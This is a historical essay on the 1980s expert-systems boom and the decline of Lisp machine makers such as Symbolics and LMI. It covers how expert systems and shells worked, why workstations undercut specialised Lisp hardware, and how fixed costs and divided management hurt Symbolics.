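# The collapse of Lisp machine makers and corporate AI groups after the expert-systems boom, and its lessons for AI safety teams

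## Expert systems, Lisp machines and the companies built on them

The expert-systems boom, a period of commercial enthusiasm for artificial intelligence, ran from about 1980 to 1987, mostly in the United States. Some companies sold expert systems, programs that apply human specialists' rules and facts to a narrow task such as diagnosing an infection or approving a credit-card charge. Others sold Lisp machines, single-user computers designed, from the processor to the operating system, to run Lisp, the main programming language of American AI research. Many large corporations set up their own AI departments. From about 1987, money and public interest declined in what people in the field call an AI winter, and most of the specialist firms shrank, merged or went bankrupt. This history is relevant to today's AI safety teams, which study or reduce the risk that a company's models cause serious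 harm, because they also depend on the budgets of companies under commercial pressure.

### Inside an expert system

Suppose a heating engineer wants to capture some of the trade's knowledge in a program. Four rules might make a start:

1. If the radiators are cold and the boiler's display is dark, then the boiler has no power.
2. If the radiators are cold, the display is bright and the pressure gauge reads below 1 bar, then the heating circuit has lost water.
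3. If the circuit has lost water and the floor under a radiator is damp, then a valve is leaking and the owner should call a plumber.
4. If the circuit has lost water and the floors are dry, then the owner should top up the water and check the gauge again in a week.

The owner of a cold house types in that the display is bright and the gauge reads 0.6. This meets all the conditions of rule 2, so the program records that the circuit has lost water. Rules 3 and 4 each need one more fact, so the program displays a question about damp floors. If the owner types "why", the program displays rule 3. Nothing in the program represents pipes, water or heat, so if a pipe has cracked under a concrete floor and the surface is still dry, rule 4 gives the owner the wrong advice.

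MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to help physicians choose antibiotics, worked along these lines but attached weights to its conclusions. Teknowledge (1981), a Stanford spin-off, printed a sample session in a sales brochure. When the physician is prompted to enter whether a case of meningitis began in hospital, he or she types "why". The program then displays a rule that treats a yes as evidence for *E. coli* with a weight of 0.75 and for *Klebsiella* with a weight of 0.5. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) called MYCIN a shallow system because it had no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatment cures them, but they thought shallow systems were the most effective approach then available for most applications.

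American Express used an expert system called the Authorizer's Assistant to help decide whether to approve charges on its cards. *Commercial Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Kingston, 1989) explained that computers already approved most charges, but a human authorizer handled those where the cardholder had not paid earlier bills or the size or pace of spending suggested fraud. The system fetched the cardholder's history and suggested polite questions for the authorizer to ask by telephone. It then assessed creditworthiness and recommended approving or declining the charge, and a further screen showed the company policy behind each conclusion. By the time it was in full production, it decided some of these charges on its own and passed the rest to an authorizer with advice, according to *The Credit Assistant* (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson, 1992).

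Inference Corporation, a software firm near Los Angeles, built the system with American Express on a Lisp machine. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis that draws on press archives and more than twenty interviews, reports that the first prototype had 520 rules and took six months. Phillips puts the internal rate of return (the discount rate at which the savings exactly repay the outlay) at 45 to 67 per cent from productivity savings alone. Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, credited the system with the work of 700 authorizers. Kingston reports that it decided 96.5 per cent of cases correctly in validation tests, compared with an average of 85 per cent for human authorizers, but Kingston's acknowledgements include an Inference employee and the figures may well be the vendor's own. The system could not interpret the name of the shop where someone presented the card,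 or make allowances for a caller whose wife had just had a premature baby.

### Shells and the slow work of filling them

An expert-system shell is a program like the heating example with its rules removed. It can still match rules to facts, display questions and print explanations, but customers enter their own rules. Stanford researchers made an early shell, EMYCIN, by removing the medical knowledge from MYCIN. Commercial shells followed, including IntelliCorp's KEE, Teknowledge's S.1 and Inference's ART, which was used to build the Authorizer's Assistant. A vendor could sell the same shell to a bank, an airline and an oil company, but someone still had to supply the rules for each one.

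That work, knowledge engineering, was slow. Bobrow and colleagues based their account of it on three projects they considered successes. Specialists' descriptions of their own methods were not enough, so the knowledge engineer watched them solve real cases, wrote down the steps in half-formal language, and then followed those steps by hand while a specialist pointed out what was missing. At first every new case exposed a gap. Developers were advised to expect to throw away virtually all of the first coded prototype, and a second or third version often followed. At Xerox, the team behind Pride, a system for designing the paper path in copiers, wrote over 20 closely typed pages of design knowledge and more than 100 pages of appendices before writing any code. The oil-services company Schlumberger learned late in building its Dipmeter Advisor, which interpreted measurements from boreholes, that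 the specialist behind the original rules worked very differently from several others.

The best-known success was R1, later XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to check and complete customers' orders for VAX computers. The prototype of early 1980 had about 750 rules. By 1986, after more than 50 person-years of work, there were about 3,500. That is roughly one additional rule per person per week, though some of the effort went into revising old rules and rebuilding the underlying software. The system configured over 97 per cent of orders for one line of VAX machines, and Bobrow and colleagues had heard that it repaid its development cost every few months. Yet DEC almost cancelled it three times, because people there had expected an instant expert and the prototype kept making mistakes. Few companies had staff who could do this kind of work. INPUT's market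 study *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985) warned that without more trained knowledge engineers expert systems might "come to a grinding halt".

### Why Lisp got its own computer

Programmers wrote many early expert systems in Lisp. The language let a program manipulate other programs as easily as data, and it made prototyping quick, which suited work where nobody knew the specification in advance.

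Lisp programs ran slowly and needed a lot of memory. Every value in Lisp carries a tag that gives its type, such as number, symbol or list, and the computer must check the tags even to add two values. An ordinary processor spent extra instructions on each check. Lisp programs were also large, and the computers at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the mid-1970s had little room for them. Their 18-bit memory addresses allowed only 262,144 locations, about a megabyte in all. Dan Weinreb, in *Rebuttal to Stallman’s Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, recalled fifteen researchers sharing one machine with a 1-megahertz processor and 2 megabytes of main memory. Tom Knight, a researcher at the laboratory, complained in a thesis of too little address space for large programs, too little computing power for intelligent programming tools, and a wasteful encoding of compiled instructions.

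Knight, Richard Greenblatt and Jack Holloway set out to give each researcher a whole computer, with a processor that handled Lisp's tags itself. They had a prototype in 1974 and a second design in 1976, and the laboratory then built about thirty machines over several years. The design included a mouse and a display with windows, when most researchers still worked at Teletypes and text-only screens. By 1980 Xerox, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford wanted machines too, and fifteen to twenty people at MIT were spending most of their time on the project, but MIT did not want to become a computer manufacturer.

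### Four companies and their backers

Two firms took up the MIT design in 1980. Greenblatt founded Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) with Stephen Wyle, a former manager at Wyle Laboratories. Russell Noftsker, a former administrator of the MIT AI Laboratory, led the founding of Symbolics. Both firms held licences from MIT and at first built essentially the same computer.

The Stanford companies sold software and came largely out of the circle around Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist who had helped found the field of expert systems. In September 1980 Feigenbaum, Peter Friedland and two medical-school researchers started IntelliGenetics to sell programs for analysing DNA. Outside biologists had begun to overload the university computer that offered the programs free. The firm then built its general shell, KEE, and changed its name to IntelliCorp. Teknowledge followed in 1981 with a staff of 20,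 again including Feigenbaum and Friedland. It began by selling a one-day briefing for managers at $750 a head, consulting, and training courses that lasted up to eleven months.

Three of the four companies began by raising venture capital. Symbolics raised $250,000 from friends and family, then $1.5 million from East Coast investors, and took in more than $70 million of venture capital over its life. At the founders' reunion transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), Feigenbaum recalled asking for $1 million for IntelliGenetics, being told this was "way too low", and getting $2 million. Greenblatt wanted LMI to grow from its own sales, but it began taking outside investment in 1983 and had raised $40 million by the end of 1985.

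Large corporations also bought shares, partly to get the technology. Texas Instruments bought a quarter of LMI in 1983. General Motors paid $3 million for 11 per cent of Teknowledge the next year, and Procter & Gamble, the telephone company NYNEX and the manufacturer FMC together invested about $10 million more.

AI companies then began selling shares to the public. IntelliGenetics went public in December 1983 with a prospectus almost entirely about biology, raising $9 million according to Phillips and about $7 million according to Friedland. In 1985 it raised over $22 million more, with a new prospectus that, by Friedland's account, was almost exclusively about expert systems. Symbolics sold shares in November 1984, and Teknowledge did so in March 1986 at 81 times its annualized operating earnings.

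DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded much of this. It had paid for almost all of the MIT laboratory's work in the 1970s, and Weinreb says that its research grants ultimately funded many of Symbolics's main customers, a dependence that hurt the company when the agency cut its spending in the late 1980s. Some smaller firms relied largely on government contracts. Brian McCune told another session of the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018) that the five founders of Advanced Decision Systems put in $10,000 each and took no outside equity until they sold the firm. Its revenue peaked at a little over $20 million a year, and much of its work came from DARPA and other federal agencies.

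### The quarrel over the MIT laboratory

Richard Stallman, a programmer at the MIT laboratory who later founded the free-software movement, has long blamed Symbolics for destroying the group there. In passages Weinreb quotes, Stallman says that Symbolics "hired away all the hackers", left the laboratory helpless, and then stopped it from adding Symbolics's improvements to MIT's version of the software. He responded by independently writing equivalents of the new features.

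Weinreb, a co-founder of Symbolics and so a party to the quarrel, rejects nearly all of this. Weinreb says that Greenblatt insisted on being chief executive and on taking no outside investment, that the rest of the group doubted Greenblatt could run a company, and that the same people would have left MIT even if there had been only one firm. The limits on sharing were part of the MIT licence that both companies had signed. Weinreb also accuses Stallman of looking at Symbolics's code while copying its features.

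The two sides also disagree about how many people Symbolics recruited from the laboratory. Weinreb counts four full-time recruits and one part-time, while Phillips writes that fourteen of the laboratory's programmers joined. Weinreb's list of twenty founders explains some of the gap, because it includes people from other parts of MIT and two who had left the laboratory before Symbolics existed. Stallman's complaint about the damage does not depend on the higher figure, since even the lower one includes Knight and Holloway, two of the three people who had started the Lisp machine.

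### How big was the industry?

Nobody knows the total with much precision. Phillips found reputable magazines printing very different figures for the same year, so any single total is a rough estimate.

INPUT estimated sales of AI software and services at $65 million in 1984 and $115 million in 1985. Professional services made up $68 million of the 1985 figure, more than half. These estimates mostly exclude Lisp machines. Phillips puts the Lisp hardware market at $85 million around 1985 and $200 million in 1986, when Symbolics had 58 per cent of sales and LMI had 13 per cent. Either hardware sales more than doubled in about a year or the two figures use different definitions.

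Forecasts varied far more. INPUT expected software and services to reach $885 million by 1990. In 1986 the magazine *Financial World* projected an AI market of $2 billion for 1990, and the consultants Arthur D. Little projected $12 billion. Phillips compares the last two with actual revenue of around $400 million but does not make clear which year that covers.

Counts of working systems are just as uncertain. Time's *Technology*, a magazine report from the boom years, estimated that 1,000 to 3,000 expert systems were in daily use and that the number was growing by half each year. But Phillips concluded that customers put very few of the decade's expert systems into use.

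### Timeline, 1980 to 1993

Most of these dates come from Phillips; the date for American Express comes from Dzierzanowski and colleagues.

- **1980:** Founders start LMI, Symbolics and IntelliGenetics.
- **1981:** Stanford researchers found Teknowledge. Japan begins its Fifth Generation Project, a national AI programme that alarms American firms and officials.
- **1983:** Texas Instruments buys a quarter of LMI. IntelliGenetics introduces KEE and goes public.
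- **1984:** IntelliGenetics becomes IntelliCorp. Texas Instruments brings out its own Lisp machine, the Explorer. Symbolics goes public.
- **1985:** Teknowledge announces that it will drop Lisp for C, a mainstream programming language.
- **1986:** Teknowledge goes public. Inference wins the American Express contract.
- **1987:** LMI files for bankruptcy in April. Symbolics lays off staff.
- **1988:** Teknowledge loses $10 million and, around the end of the year, merges with American Cimflex, a seller of factory computer systems.
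- **1989:** IntelliCorp has its last profitable year. American Express has the Authorizer's Assistant in production across the United States by November.
- **1991:** Texas Instruments discontinues the Explorer. A deal to sell IntelliCorp falls through.
- **1993:** Symbolics files for bankruptcy on January 28.

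## How general-purpose workstations undercut Lisp machines

In the early 1980s, a Lisp machine was the only practical way for one person to run a large Lisp program at a reasonable speed. By the end of the decade, general-purpose workstations (single-user computers such as those from Sun and Apollo) could do the job well enough for much less money, and they could also run many other programs.

### What the special hardware did

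To add two values x and y in Lisp, an ordinary processor needed extra instructions to deal with their tags, since either value might be a whole number, a decimal or, by mistake, a list. Symbolics built this work into its processors. In its main product line, the 3600 family, every word of memory held 32 bits of data and 4 tag bits, according to a technical summary from Symbolics (1985). Moon (1987), in *Symbolics Architecture*, described what happened during an addition. Within one cycle of about 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), separate circuits did all of this at once:

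- fetched x and y from a small, fast memory
- added them as if both were 32-bit whole numbers, and checked whether the sum was too large to fit
- checked the two tags
- decoded the next instruction.

If both tags marked small whole numbers and the sum fitted, the processor stored the sum, and the check took no extra time. Otherwise, the processor switched to a slower routine that converted the numbers to a common format or reported an error.

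*The Lisp Machine* (Withington, 1991) gives an example of an error that Lisp's checks catch. A typical C program that adds 2,147,483,647 to itself gets −2, because the true sum is too large for a signed 32-bit number, while Lisp gets the correct 4,294,967,294. Lisp programmers on ordinary computers could turn off many of the checks to regain speed, but Moon thought this unwise because large experimental programs can almost never be declared free of bugs. On Lisp machines, the tag bits used for checking added only about 10 per cent to the main memory needed.

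The hardware also helped with garbage collection, the automatic reclaiming of memory that a program no longer uses. Lisp programs constantly create small lists and abandon them moments later. Symbolics's garbage collector concentrated on these short-lived objects, but before reclaiming one it had to check whether any older object still referred to it. Searching all of memory would have been slow, since much of it was on disk. Because every word of memory carried a tag, the hardware could detect references to new objects as the program stored them and record their locations, so the collector had only a few places to search. Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, in *Symbolics, Inc*, a student paper from MIT, report Noftsker's claim that programs ran faster with the collector on than with it off. This is plausible because the collector reduced traffic between memory and disk.

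The third benefit was room for larger programs. MIT's researchers had been sharing a PDP-10, a DEC computer with 18-bit addresses. According to the *LISP Machine Progress Report*, an MIT memo of 1977, the algebra program MACSYMA had difficulty running in that small an address space, and bulky compiled code made the shortage worse. The 3600's 28-bit addresses could reach 1,024 times as many locations, about a gigabyte in all.

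Tom Knight illustrated the problem of bulky code in a master's thesis, *Implementation of a list processing machine* (1979), with a very short Lisp program for computing factorials. If n is 1, the program returns 1; otherwise it multiplies n by the factorial of n − 1. Graylin and colleagues reproduce the compiled results:

| | MIT Lisp machine | PDP-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 10 | 16 |
| Bits per instruction | 16 | 36 |
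| Total bits | 160 | 576 |

The PDP-10 version was 3.6 times as large, mostly because each instruction was longer. It used only 1.6 times as many instructions. The comparison used one tiny program, chosen by one of the Lisp machine's designers, and a rival computer from the 1960s. Newer computers had larger address spaces than the PDP-10. Moon noted that DEC's VAX, with its 32-bit addresses, gave programs the same number of usable words as the 3600. By the time Symbolics was selling the 3600, the advantage in address space over the best ordinary machines had gone, and the case for special hardware depended mainly on tags and garbage collection.

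### A lead of a few years at most

Moon, a technical director at Symbolics, published a comparison that gives a rough estimate of how much the company's design improved performance. He compared a mid-range Symbolics 3640 with the Motorola 68020, the mass-produced chip in Sun's workstations of the time, on the standard Lisp test program Boyer. With both processors adjusted to the same cycle time, the 3640 was 2.1 times as fast, even though it was doing full error checking and the 68020 program ran with the checks off. But on a Fortran test, the VAX beat the 3640 by a factor of 1.8. Moon warned readers not to take any of these numbers very seriously.

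But the 68020 that customers could buy ran 1.6 times as fast as the adjusted version used to make the comparison fair. Against the real chip, the 3640 was only about 1.3 times as fast. Symbolics's 3675 ran programs up to 50 per cent faster than the 3640, so it might have been close to twice as fast as the 68020.

A lead of that size does not last long. Phillips points to Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every eighteen months, which people often take to mean that speed doubles too. At that rate, ordinary processors would have become four times as fast from 1979 to 1982, the years Symbolics gives for research on the 3600's design. Graylin and colleagues say that the 3600 series also came out about a year late and its successors about two years late. Ordinary processors would have become 2.5 times as fast during a two-year delay alone, which is more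 than the whole benefit of the architecture in Moon's comparison.

Moon had partly anticipated this, conceding in the article that conventional hardware would always be "a couple of years ahead" in speed and price because its makers had a much larger market. Motorola and Intel could spread the cost of each new design over far more chips than Symbolics would ever sell. Moon countered that software on Lisp machines would stay a couple of years ahead because the programmers had better tools.

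### Lisp on ordinary computers

Meanwhile, Lisp compilers improved, and a good compiler can avoid much of the work that the special circuits did. If a programmer declares that n is always a small whole number, the compiler can leave out the tag check and produce a plain addition. It can also infer some undeclared types by following values through the program. Withington, McKay and colleagues (1993), in *The Symbolics Virtual Lisp Machine*, accepted that such compilers, with careful declarations, could make Lisp very competitive on standard processors. They objected that programmers should not have to write the declarations, especially while still working out what the program should do.

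The remaining tag checks took less time than the designers of Lisp machines had assumed. *Lisp on a reduced-instruction-set processor* used ten programs to find out which Lisp operations took the most time, and compared software improvements with hardware support for each. Handling tags took fairly little time even without special circuits, and minimal hardware support brought most of the benefit, so chip makers had little reason to add more.

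Gabriel wrote in *Lisp* (1991) that the language had achieved "excellent performance" and could deliver finished applications. His company, Lucid, sold Lisp for ordinary computers, so this was also a sales pitch. A related essay, *The Rise of "Worse is Better"*, judged Lisp compilers in 1987 to be about as good as C compilers, but noted that far more experts wanted to improve C. So the better compilers let people run their existing Lisp programs without buying a Lisp machine, but did not make Lisp popular.

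Symbolics was a prime supporter of Common Lisp, the dialect meant to replace a collection of incompatible ones, and nine of its technical staff sat on the committee that defined it. The common standard widened the market for Lisp software, but it also made programs easier to move from a Symbolics machine to a Sun workstation.

The other software on workstations may have mattered as much as the processors. When Symbolics started, it wrote its own operating system and programs, as every computer maker did. Then Unix spread, and Weinreb recalls that many useful Unix programs could be moved between different makers' workstations, so no single firm had to write them all. Customers wanted their Lisp programs to work with this software, or wanted to share the cost of a machine among several uses. In 1993, Symbolics was still maintaining about 1.5 million lines of its own system code. Even Noftsker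 conceded that a well-written database would run faster on a VAX.

According to Weinreb, Lisp on workstations was not quite as good as on a Symbolics machine but was good enough for most purposes, and people at Symbolics were slow to admit it.

### Falling prices and a full market

Phillips reports that the price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. That is a fall of roughly 19 per cent a year. To keep revenue level, the company had to sell about 23 per cent more machines each year, reaching 3.5 times as many by the end.

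The price of a typical sale may have fallen more slowly, since the $40,000 machine was probably a smaller model. According to Graylin and colleagues, the 3600 series still ranged from $36,000 to $125,000 in 1988, while the cheapest Sun cost $14,000. The cheapest Symbolics therefore cost 2.6 times as much as the cheapest Sun, although a Sun with enough memory and disk for serious Lisp work would have cost more than $14,000. Phillips, who interviewed Knight, says the usual price difference was about a factor of two.

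Slow processors cannot explain a gap that wide. Moon estimated that the processor usually made up less than 25 per cent of a system's cost, so even a free one would have saved less than that. Small production runs, expensive features and high margins probably contributed more. Moon later recalled a time when the computer industry had gross margins of 80 per cent, selling machines for five times what they cost to make, and said that this time was ending.

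Lisp machine makers were also competing with each other. Phillips gives their shares of a 1986 market worth about $200 million:

| Maker | Share | Approximate sales |
|---|---:|---:|
| Symbolics | 58% | $116 million |
| LMI | 13% | $26 million |
| Texas Instruments | 12% | $24 million |
| Xerox | 9% | $18 million |
| Others | 8% | $16 million |

The shares come from a trade article published that August, so they cannot reflect a full year of sales. The figure for Symbolics is plausible, since its product revenue for the 1986 fiscal year was $101.6 million. Texas Instruments could afford to lose money on Lisp machines, and its prices put pressure on the two smaller specialists. Texas Instruments may also have depended heavily on one buyer. In 1985 it signed a three-year contract with the computer maker Sperry worth $42 million, or $14 million a year if spread evenly.

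Xerox's experience suggests that price alone does not explain the failure of Lisp machines. In 1985 the company introduced two Lisp machines, at $9,995 and $15,865, about what a Sun cost three years later. Its share of machines sold must have been much larger than its 9 per cent share of revenue, but these cheap machines did not create a mass market either.

Lisp machines had few possible buyers. Harvey Newquist, who edited the newsletter *AI Trends*, estimated in 1988 that there were some 7,000 Lisp machines in the world, and suggested that there might be more machines than experienced Lisp programmers. Weinreb calls that comparison hyperbole, and nobody seems to have counted the programmers. At $40,000 each, the industry would have had to sell 5,000 machines a year to keep annual sales at $200 million. That is over 70 per cent of all the machines Newquist thought existed after about eight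 years of sales. By Phillips's account, it was clear by 1987 that almost everyone willing to buy a Lisp machine already owned one.

### Development machines without delivery machines

One way out was to sell to users of Lisp programs, who could greatly outnumber the programmers. This required a cheap delivery machine for running finished programs, as well as the expensive development machine for writing them.

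Suppose an insurance company has four programmers writing an expert system for 200 claims clerks. At 1988 starting prices, giving the programmers Symbolics machines instead of Suns costs an extra $88,000. Noftsker claimed that programmers were ten times as productive on a Symbolics machine, and even a small fraction of that gain would soon repay the difference. Equipping the clerks would cost $7.2 million with Symbolics machines and $2.8 million with Suns, and the clerks would never open the editor or the debugger. They would benefit somewhat from the constant error checking, which Moon wanted in finished programs too, but that benefit probably wouldn't be worth the extra $4.4 million.

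So the company buys Suns for the clerks, or uses computers it already has. Its programmers then have a reason to use the same kind of machine, because they can test the program on the hardware that will run it. The lack of a cheap delivery machine kept Symbolics out of the larger market for running finished programs and weakened its position in the smaller market for developing them.

Patrick Winston, a former director of the MIT AI Laboratory, told Graylin and colleagues that Symbolics was "doomed" from the beginning because it ignored delivery. Weinreb disputes this. Symbolics intended to sell through other firms that would build products on its machines, and people there often repeated the phrase "VARs and OEMs" (value-added resellers and original equipment manufacturers). By his account, only one firm, ICAD, ever made such a product, a computer-aided design system. Symbolics also worked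 on a Lisp for PCs and had a delivery project with Intel until its board cancelled it. Weinreb's version seems fairer to the company's intentions, but it supports much the same conclusion. Few software firms wanted to sell a product that ran only on an expensive machine with little other use to their customers.

### Withington's defence

In July 1991, when Symbolics was about a sixth of its former size, Withington, an employee, wrote a defence of the Lisp machine. Withington granted that the market was too small to pay for the latest chip technology, so the hardware always lagged by a few generations, but maintained that Lisp machines still matched or beat the latest RISC processors, chips with simple and very fast instructions, on Lisp benchmarks and, more often, on demanding Lisp applications. Even the companies selling Lisp for RISC machines admitted this, Withington wrote, "perhaps begrudgingly".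 In Withington's account, the machines were a good solution for a small group of very hard problems, and the trouble began when their makers tried to sell them to everyone else.

Withington gave no measurements, but Symbolics produced some two years later. Customers wanted its software on ordinary hardware, so Withington and colleagues wrote an emulator, a program that imitates the Lisp machine's processor, for a workstation with DEC's new Alpha chip. Emulation is normally slow because the chip has to carry out several of its own instructions for each one it imitates. A first version in C was too slow, so the team rewrote it in the Alpha's assembly language. The new version handled tags and memory checks in software and ran nearly as fast as Symbolics's best custom workstation. It would also get faster with every new Alpha, without Symbolics having to pay for chip design.

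The 1991 claim may still have been true when Withington made it. The company's earlier studies had found that emulation on 32-bit machines would be unacceptably slow, and the Alpha was a 64-bit chip. The team suspected that their emulator might be as fast as ordinary compiled Lisp on the same Alpha, though their evidence was partly anecdotal. If they were right, compilers alone had not closed the performance gap. But the claim did not hold for long. By November 1993, an ordinary processor could emulate the special hardware and run almost as fast.

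The defence is more convincing about the value of the Lisp machine's ideas. Withington pointed out that some new RISC chips already supported tagged data, and he hoped commercial processors would adopt more of the Lisp machine's design. Type checking still slows programs down. *Typed Architectures*, a summary of much later work by Kim and colleagues, cites an estimate that V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, spends about a quarter of its time on type checks. Kim and colleagues proposed moving those checks into hardware, and the summary gives the Symbolics 3600 as the precedent.

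## Symbolics: fixed costs and divided management as sales fell

Symbolics began losing sales to cheaper workstations in the second half of 1986. A company in that position can survive by shrinking if its costs fall with its sales, but many of Symbolics's costs did not fall. Through 1987, its two top managers also disagreed about which markets to enter.

### From the peak to 1988

Symbolics's fiscal year ended around the start of July, so fiscal 1986, its best year, ended in the middle of calendar 1986. Graylin and colleagues give its revenue from products and services, in millions of dollars:

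| Fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1986 | 101.6 | 12.6 | 114.2 |
| 1987 | 82.1 | 21.6 | 103.7 |
| 1988 | 55.6 | 25.5 | 81.1 |

Product revenue fell by $46.0 million in two years. Service revenue, which included training and consulting, grew by $12.9 million, replacing only about 28 per cent of the lost product sales. It probably replaced even less of the lost profit, since hardware had been very profitable and every training course needs an instructor. With fewer machines sold, there were also fewer new customers to train, and growth in services slowed from $9.0 million in the first year to $3.9 million in the second.

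According to a May 1988 article in *The Institute*, a news supplement for engineers, reprinted in a newsgroup post about Symbolics stock (Horton, 1988, *Re*), Symbolics had lost money for six quarters in a row, including more than $25 million in fiscal 1987. Counting back from January 1988 puts the first of those quarters in the summer of 1986. Tech Monitor, a trade news service, reported a loss of $18.1 million after charges for that quarter, roughly 70 per cent of the fiscal 1987 loss. Three quarters earlier, Symbolics had made a profit of $3.1 million.

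### Ten-year leases

In January 1986, just after that profitable quarter, Symbolics announced a ten-year lease on a factory and offices in Chatsworth, in the Los Angeles area. The Los Angeles Times' *Chatsworth Firm Signs Lease for $23 Million* (1986) reported that the company would move around August, increasing its floor space by 140 per cent, from 95,000 square feet to 228,000. It expected its staff there to grow by only 28 per cent, from 235 to 300, within a year.

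Symbolics had some grounds for the decision. More than half of the new space was for manufacturing, and during its years of rapid growth the company could not build machines fast enough to meet demand. If sales had kept growing at that pace, it would soon have needed the room. The rent averaged $2.3 million a year, about 2 per cent of fiscal 1986 revenue.

But the rent stayed the same when sales fell. At the end of fiscal 1987, Symbolics still owed more than $20 million in rent over about nine years, and had $12.1 million in cash. Phillips reports a second ten-year lease, from 1986, on offices in Burlington, Massachusetts. Symbolics tried to sublet the space it did not need, but there was a glut of offices and, as Weinreb recalls, it could not find tenants. In early 1988 it was still setting aside money for excess capacity, according to Tech Monitor.

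The leases were only one cause of the losses. In the quarter that ended on October 4, 1987, Symbolics lost $2.2 million on its operations, while a quarter's rent at Chatsworth was a little under $600,000. The company would have lost money that quarter even if it had occupied the Chatsworth building for free. It also paid rent at Burlington, but neither Phillips nor Weinreb says how much.

### Research and manufacturing

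In 1987, Symbolics spent twice the industry average on research and development, according to Graylin and colleagues. If that average is a share of revenue, as is usual, falling sales raised the company's figure even without new spending. Designing an operating system costs about the same whether the company sells a hundred machines or ten thousand, so research costs are hard to spread over a small number of customers.

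Besides an operating system, Symbolics made its own chips, circuit boards, cases and peripherals, and wrote its own email, networking and development software. "We did everything, we used no software from anyone else," Moon told the MIT students. When the researchers wanted high-resolution monitors that no supplier sold, Symbolics built them. Its programmers then wrote window systems for them, and later an online manual with links between its pages. Moon thought the monitors were secondary to the company's main goal. He also thought the company had wasted a lot of time on early versions of displays, laser printers and networks that other firms made better and cheaper a few years later.

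The students also interviewed Howard Shrobe, a former Symbolics engineer, and asked whether general management had trouble controlling the research department. Shrobe replied that it had always seemed to be the researchers who had trouble controlling management.

Some of this work had uses outside AI. History of CG's *Symbolics Graphics Division* credits Symbolics with the first workstation that could lock its picture to an outside video signal, which is useful for combining computer graphics with video. Building everything in-house was reasonable in 1980, when, as Moon recalled, there was no standard software worth running. After Unix changed that, Symbolics kept paying to develop nearly all of its own software. Graylin and colleagues tend to treat the company's technical ambitions as indiscipline from the start, which seems fair for the later years but harsh for the first few.

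Manufacturing everything in-house created a similar problem. A company that buys its monitors can order fewer when sales fall, but Symbolics had its own factory and production staff to pay for. The factory was in California, across the country from most of the designers. Graylin and colleagues say Symbolics put it there because the manufacturing manager lived in California and the president had a home there. They add that some board members pressed the company to bring its operations together, and that the split made it harder to find new investors.

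People who were there disagree about how much harm the split did. Phillips, drawing on an interview with Knight, writes that the arrangement worked "remarkably well" because each group knew what it was responsible for. Weinreb calls the split a real problem. Many of the designers came from software or university research and had little experience preparing a computer for mass production. According to Graylin and colleagues, they added features and set specifications that raised costs and delayed products for little benefit.

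### Software that came only with a machine

Between 1986 and 1988, many potential customers wanted Symbolics's software but not its hardware, and they could not buy one without the other. Graylin and colleagues consider this bundling a serious marketing mistake and say the company did not switch fully to selling software until 1993.

Separating the two would have been harder than they suggest. Genera, the company's operating system and programming tools, depended on the special processor, and emulation was still too slow, so the company could not have sold Genera to Sun owners in 1987. It could have rewritten some of the tools for ordinary Lisp systems, and it started to. It developed CLOE, a Lisp for PCs, and worked with Gold Hill, another Lisp company, so that customers could write a program on a Symbolics machine and run it on a conventional one.

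Symbolics also had a financial reason to hesitate. If it had sold its tools separately for, say, $5,000, each customer who bought them instead of a $40,000 machine would have reduced its revenue by $35,000, and it would have needed seven more software customers to make up the difference. Those customers might have existed, since far more people owned ordinary workstations than Lisp machines. But the company would have lost hardware sales first, while it was already losing money.

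Weinreb says Symbolics also never advertised its excellent programming tools for Fortran, C and Ada, which included an editor that could analyze the meaning of the code. These tools could have attracted programmers who did not use Lisp, although those programmers would still have needed a reason to pay for a Lisp machine.

### Sear and Noftsker

Symbolics had management trouble well before the slump. By early 1984, it had 300 employees and its venture investors thought Noftsker was spending too much. He stepped down as chief executive that April but remained chairman. Phillips reports that John Kulp, who had led research and development, became chief operating officer and started selling the next model, the 3670, before it was ready. Customers stopped ordering the existing 3600 and waited for the new machine. The board brought Noftsker back and Kulp left. Noftsker then shipped 3670s that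 did not yet work so that the company could record the sales, and had them fixed afterwards.

The company went public that November anyway. According to Graylin and colleagues, demand in those years was so strong that Symbolics would have succeeded despite almost any number of mistakes.

In December 1986, after the losses had started, the board hired Brian Sear as chief operating officer. Sear had been an executive at the electronics company GenRad and had consulted for Symbolics. Graylin and colleagues say that Symbolics had been looking for a chief executive throughout its years of growth and had interviewed more than forty candidates without hiring one. Weinreb is "pretty sure" that the search began only when the trouble did. Depending on which account is right, the board either knew for years that the company needed a different leader and could not choose one, or did not look for one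 until sales were already falling.

Sear, the chief operating officer, cut staff and held down research spending. He wanted to sell to a broad market, as Sun did, and to offer the hardware and software separately. Noftsker, the chief executive, wanted to concentrate on expensive machines for symbolic processing. Phillips gives a slightly different account, in which Sear wanted to focus on current products and Noftsker on new hardware designs. For about a year, Sear tried to restrain a research department that supported Noftsker. Many of its researchers had worked with Noftsker before Symbolics existed.

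Sear later said that Noftsker and other founders were brilliant people who wanted another leap like the one of 1983 and 1984, and so "tended to downplay taking care of current customers". Weinreb disputes this, saying that people at Symbolics worked hard to look after customers and that this is one reason so many of them still feel nostalgic about the company.

Evidence from the time partly supports Weinreb. Tech Monitor reported that when Symbolics announced layoffs in early 1988, it said it would add people in customer service. Service revenue had also doubled in two years, though that could reflect more paid consulting rather than better care. But Sear may have been thinking more of product plans than of repairs and telephone support, and on product plans Moon's recollection is closer to Sear's. Moon did not think that changes in the market or the customer base had much effect on the company's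 technical work. Symbolics could have serviced its existing machines well while paying little attention to what their owners wanted to buy next.

The conflict ended in January 1988, which Graylin and colleagues misprint as January 1998. They write that the board, tired of the arguments, forced out both Sear and Noftsker. Phillips writes that the two men took their disagreement to the board and both decided to resign. Tech Monitor reported at the time that Sear had resigned as president, chief operating officer and director, while Noftsker had resigned only as chief executive and would stay on as non-executive chairman. These accounts are compatible if the board pushed both men to resign but let Noftsker remain as chairman.

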